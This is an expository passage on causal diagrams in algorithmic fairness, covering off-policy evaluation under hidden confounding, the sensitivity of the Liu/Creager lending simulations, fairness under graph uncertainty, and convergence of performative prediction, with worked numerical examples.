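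Simulations show that proxies can work when these conditions hold. In a sepsis simulator described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the physician knows whether a patient has diabetes, but the analyst's data only partly record this. Bennett and Kallus used earlier and current clinical observations as the two proxies. Their method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases in which naive estimates failed. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy method, PACE, achieved 65% higher reward under confounding in environments they designed to test such methods.

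When no single dataset has everything the analyst needs, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines several, which may come from places other than the one where the policy will be used. The datasets can supply proxies, or they can supply instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the decision. The method then chooses the policy whose worst plausible value is highest, given the remaining statistical uncertainty. The analyst has to know which causal relationships are the same across places, and the proxies and instruments must be informative enough to determine the answer.

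### Learning against the worst case

A third response sets no limit on hidden confounding and needs no proxies. It looks for a policy that does as well as possible in the worst model that fits the data. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this lower bound on the long-run value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ × average future value after a in the data]
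+ (1 − P(a | s)) × [worst possible reward + γ × future value from the worst next state]

Here P(a | s) is how often the old policy chose action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the average recorded reward when it did. The first line uses the recorded data for cases in which the old policy took the action, and the second uses the worst possible outcome for all other cases.

For one round of lending, the worst possible reward is −4, so the lower bound for lending is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.85, the same as with no restriction on Λ. For refusing, the formula gives 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2. Because −1.85 is higher than −2, a bank that relied on these bounds would lend to everyone and lose 0.50 per applicant, when refusing everyone would lose nothing. The lower bound for lending is still valid, since −0.50 is above −1.85, but it doesn't ensure that the bank picks the better action. To avoid the mistake,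 the analyst has to add to the calculation the fact that a refusal always earns zero.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 Atari video games. A skilled program played with the full screen visible, and the learner saw the program's moves and rewards but only part of the screen. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent's position. The skilled program tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the data than they are.

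They compared their method with standard deep Q-networks, which train a neural network to predict the long-run reward of each action. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. On a scale where the skilled player scores 1, the averages across the 12 games were:

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case method, from the skilled player's games | 1.04 |
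| Standard network, from the skilled player's games | 0.10 |
| Standard network, from its own games on the partly hidden screen | 0.13 |

The worst-case method beat the skilled player in seven games, though in Breakout it scored only 131 to the skilled player's 219. Hidden confounding may not explain the whole gap between the methods. Even if nothing is hidden, a standard network can badly overrate actions that the skilled player rarely takes, and the worst-case method gives those actions lower values. Comparing it with other methods that are cautious about rare actions would help separate the two explanations. The standard network that played its own games also began to improve after about three million steps, so the scores in the table partly depend on how long the learners trained.

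The lower bound assumes that rewards have known limits, that there are finitely many actions and that the hidden factor is drawn independently at every step. The games don't strictly meet the last condition, because an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. Li and colleagues could confirm that the method worked anyway by running it in the games, but a bank that has only old records can't test a new policy this way.

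## How much do errors in the lending model change its conclusions?

Creager and colleagues twice tested how much the results of Liu and colleagues' lending model depend on its parts, each time changing one part and rerunning the simulation. Unlike in their off-policy experiment, they treated all the equations as known, so the differences between runs come from the changes they made rather than from estimation error.

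### A credit bureau that raises low scores

In the original model, the bank bases its decisions on the same score, X, that an applicant's chance of repaying depends on. For the first experiment, Creager and colleagues separated these two roles. X became a person's underlying creditworthiness, which a credit bureau turned into a reported score, X̂. The arrow from X to T became X → X̂ → T, while the arrow from X to Y stayed. If the bureau reports X unchanged, the model is the same as before.

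The bureau then raises every score below 600 to 600. Creager and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a bureau profits from accurate scores. They use it as a rough stand-in for an outsider who wants to help disadvantaged applicants without considering anyone's group membership.

The printed formula for the new score is min(X, 600), which would lower every score above 600 to 600 and leave the rest unchanged. The text describes a minimum score of 600, which is max(X, 600). The results also fit max(X, 600), because they change at thresholds below 600, where the printed formula would have a bank accept exactly the same people as before.

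When the bank's threshold for the protected group is below 600, that group's average outcome gets worse. In their shorter case study, Creager and colleagues add that the average score change is then negative. To see why, suppose a group has equal numbers of people with scores of 450, 550, 590 and 700, who repay with probabilities 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. As before, a repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150.

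| Bank's threshold | Change in average score, true scores | Change in average score, minimum of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | +13.1 | +13.1 |
| 580 | +15.0 | −9.4 |
| 500 | +11.3 | −9.4 |
| 400 | −9.4 | −9.4 |

With a threshold of 620, the bureau's change makes no difference, because a reported score of 600 is still too low. At 580 or 500, the change makes the bank lend to everyone, as it already did at 400. The bank could raise its threshold to 600, but then it would refuse the people at 590, whom a loan would help on average. The reported scores no longer distinguish them from the people at 450, so the bank can't get back to +15.

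The bank's profit also changes, more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Creager and colleagues explain that demographic parity, the stricter constraint here, leads the bank to lend to more people with raised scores, who are unlikely to repay and disproportionately belong to the minority. This ranking depends on the two groups' scores.

An analyst who used a single node for the reported and true scores would miss the harm. In that diagram, raising a person's score to 600 also makes them repay like someone whose true score is 600. If that person's repayment probability is 0.7, the forecast for the group in the table is +18.8 when the bank lends to everyone, but the true figure is −9.4. The lending simulator in the software package WhyNot avoids this mistake as the experiment does, by showing the bank the reported score while making repayment depend on the true score and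 the applicant's group.

### Repayment that depends on score alone

The second experiment runs for several rounds, with the bank following equal opportunity. Each new score depends on the last score, the decision and whether the person repaid. Group has no direct effect on the new score, but it affects the decision and repayment in every round, so its influence lasts.

In the baseline, the probability of repayment depends on both score and group. Creager and colleagues then replaced the two groups' repayment rates with a pooled rate, which is the rate for everyone with a given score. They did this in two ways:

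- In the bank's thresholds: the bank uses the pooled rates to set its thresholds, but people still repay according to score and group.
- In the world: people actually repay at the pooled rates.

The first version shows what would happen to applicants if a bank made this mistake. The second shows how far off a forecast would be if the forecaster made it.

In the shorter case study, Creager and colleagues plot the differences from the baseline over about eight rounds. Neither version had much effect on the bank's profit per applicant. The axis for that difference goes up to only 0.014, in units where a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4. The groups' scores moved much more, especially when the repayment rates changed in the world itself, and the axis for the change in a group's average score goes up to 20 points.

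These figures have different units, but both depend on the repayment rate. If everyone gets a loan, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes profit by 0.05 per applicant and the average score by 2.25 points. An error of 0.014 in profit corresponds to an error of about 0.3 percentage points in the repayment rate, and an error of 20 points in the score corresponds to about 9 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the largest errors may occur in different rounds and errors in scores can build up over time. Still, the choice of units probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

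### Why profit can look right

Creager and colleagues call the bank's profits "surprisingly robust", but the way they pooled the rates explains much of this. If P(a | x) is the share of people with score x who belong to group a, the pooled rate is

ρ(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) ρ(x, a)

Pooling overstates repayment in one group and understates it in the other, and the two errors cancel in the total. For example, suppose 1,000 people have the same score, 200 from a minority and 800 from the majority, and all of them get loans.

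| | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Pooled repayment rate | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| True profit per loan | −1.00 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Profit per loan with pooled rates | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| True score change | −15 | +52.5 | +39 |
| Score change with pooled rates | +39 | +39 | +39 |

A bank that checked this model against its accounts would find that it predicted the repayment rate and the profit correctly. But the model predicts that loans at this score raise the minority's average by 39 points, when they lower it by 15. It also predicts that the gap between the groups stays the same, when it grows by 67.5 points. The error in the minority's average is four times as large as the error in the majority's, because the minority is a quarter of the majority's size.

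The cancellation is exact only in the first round, and only if the bank lends to the same scores in both groups. Equal opportunity usually requires different thresholds, and between the two thresholds only one group gets loans, so the errors there don't cancel. In later rounds, the mix of groups at each score also drifts from the mix used to calculate the pooled rates. This may be why the profit errors in the experiment are small but not zero.

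When the mistake affects only the thresholds, profit also stays steady for another reason. If a profit-maximising bank lends to slightly too many people, the extra loans fall just below its break-even repayment probability of 0.8 and lose almost nothing. But each of these loans raises the borrower's score by 30 points on average. A wrong threshold that extends loans to another 10% of a group near the break-even point therefore hardly changes profit but raises the group's average score by about 3 points. This can be only part of the explanation, because an equal-opportunity bank doesn't lend exactly up to the break-even point in each group.

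Other measures of a lender's success can mislead in a similar way. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders whose loss depends on how many wrong decisions they make, and shows that this loss can fall after a lender deploys a policy because its applicants have become less qualified. For instance, if everyone in a group repays with probability 0.5, half of the lender's decisions will be wrong whatever it does. If the probability falls to 0.1, the lender can refuse everyone and be wrong only 10% of the time.

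### A wrong equation or a missing arrow?

Creager and colleagues say in a footnote that their second experiment tests wrong functional forms, not wrong causal structure. That is right for the version in which only the bank's thresholds change, because the simulation keeps every arrow in the causal diagram. But in the other version, group disappears from the repayment equation, which amounts to deleting the arrow from A to Y.

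The footnote is still defensible, because a diagram with the arrow also allows an equation that ignores group. Any missing arrow can therefore be described as an extreme functional error in a diagram that includes it.

The distinction matters more for what an analyst does next. An analyst whose diagram includes the arrow will put group into the repayment model and, with enough suitable data, can correct a badly fitting curve. Without the arrow, the analyst has no reason to include group and may also adjust for the score alone, which leaves confounding if the old policy treated the groups differently. The second experiment couldn't reveal this kind of harm because it didn't estimate anything from records.

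In their paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues describe the examples of Creager and colleagues, including the off-policy experiment, as cases in which misspecified causal structure leads to an undesired effect. That description fits the deleted arrow, but not the off-policy experiment, in which both estimators adjusted for the right variables. It fits the credit bureau example only if someone forecasts the effects of the bureau's new rule with a diagram that omits the bureau. Valdrighi and colleagues also note that the off-policy work has no theoretical analysis.

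*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) later deletes the same kind of arrow and does call this a structural error. It tests a measure of discrimination on a simulated decision-maker known to discriminate. The measure is 0.430 with the correct diagram but 0.012 without the arrow from A to Y, so the audit misses the discrimination. Adding an arrow that shouldn't be there barely changes the result, to 0.445. The fall is probably close to automatic, since a measure of influence along a forbidden path has little to detect once that path is removed from the diagram. The extra arrow is less harmful because the data can show that its effect is small. But this was one extra arrow in one diagram, and others could do more harm, for example by leading an analyst to adjust for the wrong variables.

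The arrow from A to Y may not belong in the lending diagram. Liu and colleagues let repayment rates differ by group in their simulations because the real data do, but they suggest that the scores may instead be wrong by different amounts for different groups. In that case, group would have an arrow to the reported score, and people with the same true creditworthiness would repay at the same rate. Both diagrams could fit the same records, but only under the second would the difference in repayment at each score disappear if the bureau corrected its scores. Under the first, the bureau would have no such error to correct. Creager and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that their diagram treats race as a cause of people's credit scores, when race is something society ascribes to them.

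### Errors that the experiments did not try

Liu and colleagues left it to future work to test how well their approach withstands errors in the model. Creager and colleagues tried a few changes in one model, so their results don't show how much harm other errors could do. The errors in profit were small in this experiment, but they could be larger in another market or with a different mistake.

The score changes are an obvious possible source of error, because the researchers chose them. In the earlier example, the bank lends to 20% of group A without a fairness rule and to 80% with demographic parity. The first and last rows below use the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's average score drops after a first serious student-loan delinquency, for borrowers with low and high scores.

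| Points lost on a default | No rule | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | +11.8 | +14.6 |
| 150 | +10.5 | −3.0 |
| 171 | +10.1 | −8.9 |

Demographic parity is better for the group than no rule if a default lowers a borrower's score by 87 points, but it lowers the group's average score if the drop is 150 points. The diagram's arrows and the bank's profit are the same in both cases, so the bank couldn't tell from its accounts which number is right. A drop closer to 87 may be more realistic for people with low scores, and a disadvantaged group has more of them. But a delinquent student loan isn't the same as a default on a new bank loan, and the 75-point gain for a repayment is just as uncertain.

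Valdrighi and colleagues find a similar dependence in their 2026 study of delayed costs, which uses real credit scores and an adapted version of the same model. They ask when a lender that gives fairness little weight would have done better on both fairness and its own losses by giving it more, once applicants' scores have responded to its decisions. If refusals cost the lender nothing, this happens at small fairness weights. The smallest weight that does better on both measures rises as the score gain from repayment grows relative to the score drop from default. A lender with the right diagram but the wrong ratio of gain to drop could therefore give fairness too little weight, leaving both itself and its applicants worse off.

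## Can data reveal that a diagram is wrong?

Creager and colleagues could measure the harm from a wrong equation because they had written the right one. A bank has only its records, but these can sometimes contradict a causal diagram. A missing arrow between two recorded variables usually implies that they are unrelated once the analyst adjusts for the right other variables. For example, suppose a diagram has arrows from group to score and from score to the decision, but none from group to the decision. People with the same score should then have the same chance of a loan in either group. If, at a score of 620, the bank accepts 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other, and chance can't explain the difference, the diagram is wrong.

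Repeated decisions allow more checks. The Fair-MDP has no arrow from last year's decision to this year's, so among people with the same group and current score, the bank should accept last year's borrowers and last year's refused applicants at the same rate. If everyone has the same score and makes the same impression in both years, the loan officer who accepts 90% of applicants who make a good impression and 10% of the others will accept 82% of last year's borrowers and 18% of the people refused last year. A diagram without the impression implies 50% for both, so the records contradict it. But the records don't show what the diagram is missing, because an officer who looked up last year's decision could produce the same acceptance rates.

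If each year's impression is unrelated to the last, both rates are 50%, and the confounder can't be detected from them. A single round gives even less to check, because a diagram of this year's score, the decision and next year's score has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independence. Any records would fit it, whether or not a hidden factor affects both the decision and next year's score.

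### Different diagrams, same records

Even without hidden factors, several diagrams can fit the same data. Suppose half of a population has a steady job. Of these people, 80% have savings and 80% have a good credit score. Among everyone else, 20% have savings and 20% have a good score. Savings and score are independent among people with the same job status. Three diagrams imply exactly this independence, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if a government gave everyone savings.

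| Diagram | Possible explanation | Good scores if everyone had savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings → job → score | Savings pay for training, and wages pay the bills | 68% |
| Savings ← job → score | Wages build savings and pay the bills | 50% |
| Savings ← job ← score | Employers check credit, and wages build savings | 50% |

More records of the same kind would never distinguish between these diagrams. Such records can rule out a fourth diagram, savings → job ← score, in which the job is a collider. That diagram implies that savings and score are unrelated in the whole population, but 68% of people with savings have a good score, compared with 32% of people without. Software that learns diagrams from data uses colliders this way to find the direction of some arrows, and leaves the other lines without a direction.

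The software also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are unrelated in the data only where the diagram implies it. A fairness rule can break this assumption. Suppose one group has lower scores, and the bank gives it a lower threshold to achieve demographic parity. Group then influences the decision through both the score and the threshold, and the two effects cancel out. As a result, group and decision are unrelated overall but related among people with the same score. A collider produces the same pattern, so standard software would return a diagram in which the decision influences the score.

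Dates would prevent that mistake, since the bank knew the score before it decided. Dates can also rule out diagrams in the table. If savings come from 2024 records, jobs from 2025 and scores from 2026, only the top diagram has its arrows in the right order. But the order doesn't prove that savings helped anyone find a job. Family wealth might explain both. The records could then look the same, but giving everyone savings would leave the share of good scores at 50%. Someone who expects to lose a job may also borrow first, so the loan precedes the job loss without causing it. And the date on file may be when somebody recorded an event rather than when it happened.

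### Fairness under every diagram that fits

If the data are consistent with several diagrams, a developer can try to make a model fair under all of them. Chikahara (2026) does this in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* for interventional fairness, which requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The developer can hold fixed any features that are legitimate grounds for the decision, such as the result of a strength test for a physically demanding job.

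Learning a diagram of many individual variables takes many independence tests, and the errors add up. Chikahara's method instead groups the variables into clusters and learns a diagram of the clusters, which takes far fewer tests. It then proceeds as follows:

1. List the sets of clusters that could be the direct causes of the sensitive attribute, given the lines that have no direction. Leave out any set that would create a cycle or a collider that the data rule out.
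2. Add clusters to each set where necessary, so that for the true diagram at least one set blocks every back-door path.
3. For each set, use inverse-propensity weights to estimate how much the predictions would change under an intervention on the sensitive attribute.
4. Train the model to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the largest of these estimates.

For example, suppose a hiring model recommends 60% of citizens and 40% of foreigners, but treats people with the same education alike. The data show that nationality and education are linked, but not which influences the other. If nationality influences education, then nationality changes the recommendation rate by 20 percentage points. If education influences nationality, perhaps because some foreign students later become citizens, the analyst must adjust for education, and the effect is zero. The method penalises the model for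 the full 20 points. This protects against the worse possibility, but may make the model less accurate to remove an effect that doesn't exist.

The method guarantees fairness only across diagrams that meet its assumptions: no hidden confounders among the features, no cycles between clusters, and faithfulness. A feedback loop can easily create a cycle between clusters. If an analyst puts all of a person's scores in one cluster and all the decisions in another, arrows run in both directions between them, because each score influences a decision that influences the next score. Clustering by year would avoid the cycle. Chikahara reports that the method could still enforce fairness in experiments where the clusters formed cycles, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

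The table compares the method with alternatives on simulated data with 45 variables and on a German credit dataset. Unfairness is a distance between the distributions of predictions under different interventions, so zero is best. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The classes here are good and bad credit risks.

| Method | Simulated: prediction error | Simulated: unfairness | German: AUC | German: unfairness |
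|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.554 | 0.081 | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| Leave out the sensitive attributes | 0.793 | 0.046 | 0.695 | 0.101 |
| Earlier method of Zuo and colleagues | 0.671 | 0.040 | 0.756 | 0.082 |
| Earlier method of Li and colleagues (2024) | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.750 | 0.151 |
| Clusters | 0.669 | 0.020 | 0.760 | 0.065 |

Both earlier methods use diagrams of individual variables, which are harder to learn when there are many variables. In simulations with only 15 variables, unfairness was 0.060 for the cluster method and 0.064 to 0.071 for the alternatives that try to reduce unfairness. This gap is well within the variation between datasets.

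The German result is weaker evidence than the simulated one. Nobody knows the true diagram for the German data, so Chikahara measured unfairness with one from an earlier study. If that diagram is wrong, the figures in the last column may be wrong too.

### How much bias would change the verdict?

An analyst can also keep one diagram and ask how wrong the data would have to be to overturn the conclusion drawn from it. The earlier bounds under hidden confounding did this for a policy's profit, and Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) do it for measures of fairness in *The Fragility of Fairness*.

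Suppose a bank's data include 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority. The bank accepts half of each group, and 80% of the people in each group who would repay, so demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold exactly in the data. In the minority, it accepts 50 people, including 40 of the 50 who would repay. Now suppose the data omit another 20 people from the minority, about 2% of the population, and that all 20 would repay but the bank would refuse them. The minority's acceptance rate is then really 50/120, or 42%, and its acceptance rate among people who would repay is 40/70, or 57%. Omitting these 20 people hides a gap of 8 percentage points in demographic parity and 23 in equal opportunity.

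Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. The analyst adds the source of bias to the diagram and sets a limit on its size. Software then searches the structural causal models that fit both the diagram and the data, and returns the lowest and highest possible values of the fairness measure. The auditor needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction, not the features behind the prediction. The paper covers three kinds of bias:

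- Proxy bias: the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when an employer uses performance reviews to measure the quality of employees.
- Selection bias: the data omit part of the population, such as people whom the bank refused.
- Policy bias: another decision by the same organisation affects the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates affect repayment.

They also checked how often these biases occur in the benchmark datasets used by fairness researchers, leaving out those without a realistic task. They report selection bias in 85% of the datasets. Their itemised list marks it in 11 out of 12 (92%), but the text gives the total as 14, and the published percentages fit a total of 13. With any of these totals, selection bias is present in more than three-quarters of the datasets. In the German credit data, for instance, defaults are known only for people who were already customers.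 The list shows which biases are present, but not how large they are.

To see how much such biases matter, Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 models on each dataset, using three types of model and six fairness constraints. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as expected, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Measures of whether predictions are equally reliable for both groups were the most fragile. For one dataset on incomes, the researchers allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The highest possible disparity in equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, then reached the measure's maximum. Demographic parity's robustness is not a reason to prefer it as a goal, since enforcing it can lower a group's credit scores.

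The range also depends on which arrows the diagram includes. COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but the data include only offences that came to light. Suppose the tool flagged 70 of 100 people who went on to reoffend. If the police catch 60% of reoffenders regardless of their features, the data include 60 reoffenders, 42 of whom were flagged. The flagged share is still 70%, and it would be the same whatever percentage the police caught. But the police may be more likely to catch people with long criminal records, whom the tool also tends to flag. If they catch 49 of the flagged reoffenders and 11 of the others, the flagged share in the data is 82%.

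If the diagram leaves out the arrow from people's features to the recorded outcome, the second case is ruled out and the range for this rate shrinks to a single value. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security in this way, and they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

Some selection bias results from feedback, as when women don't apply to a firm because they know it discriminates. An analyst can treat their absence as selection bias, but must first decide that they belong in the comparison. Fawkes and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has difficulty when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. This limits its use for feedback through a whole group or market.

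### Randomising the prediction

An experiment can answer questions that old records can't. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for whether predictions change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a bank charges a high interest rate when it predicts a default. More of these borrowers default, but they may have been riskier to begin with. In the test, the bank assigns each borrower a prediction by tossing a coin, sets the interest rate to match, and records who defaults. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a statistically significant difference in their default rates shows that the predictions affect repayment.

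If α₀ and α₁ are the default rates after the two predictions, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of people needed for each prediction as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The 3.84 is the threshold for a chi-squared test at the 5% significance level. With N people per prediction, the expected difference just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many people.

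| Default rates after the two predictions | N from the formula | N for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 31 | 63 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 687 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,800 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. A bank that could randomise only 1,000 predictions of each kind would probably miss a rise in the default rate from 10% to 11%, even though that rise could mean thousands of extra defaults among a large bank's customers.

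They tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomised the position of recommended items. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This is a useful check of the statistics, but an item's position isn't really a prediction, so the result doesn't show that predictions affected anyone's behaviour.

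The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose a high interest rate pushes one group into arrears but makes another, equally large group budget more carefully. If defaults rise by 5 points in one group and fall by 5 points in the other, the test will detect no effect, although the policy has created a gap of 10 points. As Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge, the test can show that predictions affect outcomes but can't show that they don't. An analyst worried about fairness should therefore test each group separately, which requires data on more people.

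Like other live tests, randomising predictions can be costly or unethical. It also tests only the arrow from the prediction to the outcome. To check whether a loan changes next year's score, the bank would have to randomise loans and wait a year. Any effect on who applies might spread to people outside the experiment.

### Forecasts that specify the action

Suppose 10% of borrowers default at a low interest rate and 15% at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate if it forecasts that more than 12% will default. If it forecasts 10%, it charges the low rate and 10% default. If it forecasts 15%, it charges the high rate and 15% default. Either forecast comes true, so the bank would find no mistake by checking its forecast against its records. When a forecast changes the outcome in this way, it may help to forecast something else.

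In other cases no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If forecasters predict many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If they predict few, the government does nothing and there are many. The solution is to forecast the outcome of each action: many cases without distancing, and few with it. That forecast is correct whatever the government does. Similarly, the bank could forecast a default rate of 10% at the low interest rate and 15% at the high one.

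Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast exists in every model that fits a given diagram if and only if the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. This condition fails if an alarming forecast also makes people stay at home without being told to, because the forecast then affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the government's action. It also fails if the action and the outcome have a hidden common cause, because the action is then a collider on a path between the forecast and the outcome and doesn't block it. In either case, an analyst who knows only the diagram can't rule out a model in which every forecast changes the outcome in a way that makes the forecast wrong.

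Records also can't confirm the forecast for an action that nobody takes. Suppose patients recover with probability 0.5 on treatment A and 0.25 on treatment B, and a clinic uses whichever has the higher forecast. It pays its forecaster more for a lower average squared error. An honest forecaster gets an error of 0.25, because the clinic uses A, whose results are hard to predict. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B steers the clinic to B and gets an error of 0.19. The recovery rate halves, but the records match the forecast for B and contain nothing about A.

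Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't prevent this in general, even when the action blocks every path. One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the patients do, so that the forecaster no longer benefits from misleading the clinic. Using both treatments some of the time would also produce the missing records.

### When the dispute is about the variable

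Some errors are conceptual, and no dataset or experiment would reveal them. For example, Creager and colleagues acknowledge the objection that race is an ascribed social position and not a cause of credit scores. Two analysts could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the diagram should have an arrow from race to score.

Part of the difficulty is saying what an intervention on race would be. A researcher could change the race stated on a loan application and see whether the decision changed. This would test how the lender reacts to the label but leave the applicant's schooling, neighbourhood and inherited wealth as they were. These may account for much of the difference in scores, and they are part of what critics mean by a social position.

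The objection affects some methods more than others. Off-policy evaluation changes the lending rule, not anyone's race, and uses group only as a variable to adjust for. Fawkes and colleagues suggest a reading of their diagrams that also avoids interventions on race. In this reading, group membership indicates which diagram applies to a person, and the arrows from it show statistical differences rather than causes. But interventional fairness, the measure Chikahara uses, compares predictions under interventions on the sensitive attribute. If no such intervention makes sense for race, that comparison has no clear meaning, however many diagrams the method considers.

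Drawing the arrow between race and credit score at least lets people dispute it, which is the usual defence of causal diagrams. Someone who simply includes race among a model's inputs makes no explicit claim about how the two are related. A critic who rejects the arrow can propose a different diagram, such as one with separate nodes for how lenders classify a person and for family wealth. But this helps only if people notice the mistake, and they may not question a single node labelled "race" because it looks so familiar.

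Some evidence suggests that outside knowledge improves causal diagrams. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, describe building these diagrams as error-prone. They found that algorithms learn more accurate diagrams when given the background knowledge naturally available in fairness problems, and that this helps to assess fairness accurately. They also call for including stakeholders. Their result concerns knowledge that an algorithm uses while building a diagram, which is different from a loan officer or borrower finding a mistake in a finished one. A direct test would give such people diagrams with planted errors and count how many they found.

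## What can be proved once the diagram is accepted?

Data can rule out some causal diagrams but can't confirm one, so most theorists accept a diagram and ask what follows from it. Their results give four different kinds of guarantee:

- Identification: the diagram and the records together determine the quantity the analyst wants, such as the profit of a new policy.
- Estimation: an estimate from a limited number of people is probably close to that quantity.
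- Convergence: a procedure that keeps updating a model eventually settles on one.
- Robustness: the conclusion still holds if the diagram is wrong.

Identification, estimation and convergence can each be mathematically correct and still lead a bank to a false conclusion if they all start from the same wrong diagram. This happened to the bank whose diagram left out the loan officer's unrecorded impressions. According to that diagram, the records identify the profit from lending to everyone, and a large sample gives a precise estimate of 0.30 per applicant. A program that searches for the most profitable policy settles on lending to everyone, and the bank then loses 0.50 per applicant.

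Creager and colleagues offered a common language, standard estimators and simulations. They relied on the back-door criterion for identification and proved no theorems about error size or convergence. Many of the convergence results come from performative prediction, which developed separately.

### When does retraining settle down?

Suppose a bank offers lower interest rates to people it expects to repay, which makes them more likely to repay. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, its predictions change, and so do the interest rates and the next round of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles down. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. Each round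 of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss measures prediction error. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

Here is one of their examples with numbers and a lending story added. Two groups have equal size, with X = 1 for group 1 and X = −1 for group 2. A bank's model predicts that a person will repay a loan with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a more favourable prediction raises it. If the bank starts with θ = 0, it predicts 50% for everyone, but 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 repay. It retrains the model and predicts 70% and 30%, but now 74% and 26% repay. With repeated retraining, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

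Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three terms are:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the distribution of the data moves when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves around the best model. With a sharp curve, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

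Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.2, and β and γ are both 2 because the loss is the squared error. Each round therefore cuts the distance to a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there, and crowd onto it otherwise. When the app predicts a jam, the road is clear, so it retrains and predicts a clear road, which then jams. The predictions will alternate forever because no stable model exists. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can swing between two extremes no matter how weakly the data respond to the model.

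*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence under a weaker condition, ε < γ/((1 − α)β), when the data respond only partly to the model. Here α is zero in the standard setting and larger when the response is weaker.

A bank that retrains on real data doesn't need a diagram of how people respond. But using the same model θ in two different years must produce the same data distribution, D(θ). A recession would break this condition, and so would credit scores that build up from year to year.

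Convergence doesn't make the final model precise either. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that each model is trained on data shaped by the previous model, and so inherits its errors. Suppose each model passes on 90% of its error, and each round adds a new independent error of the same typical size. The standard error eventually becomes 2.3 times that of a single round. A 95% confidence interval that ignored the inherited errors would then contain the stable model only about 61% of the time. The paper derives intervals that include these errors. To compute these intervals, an analyst must estimate how strongly the data respond to the model, for example by making small deliberate changes to the policy.

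### Why a stable model can be inaccurate or unfair

A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, compared with other models tested on those same data. Another model might produce data that are easier to predict. The optimal model is the one with the lowest error when each model is tested on its own data. In the lending example, the two differ:

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, groups 1 and 2 | Actual repayment, groups 1 and 2 | Average squared error |
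|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

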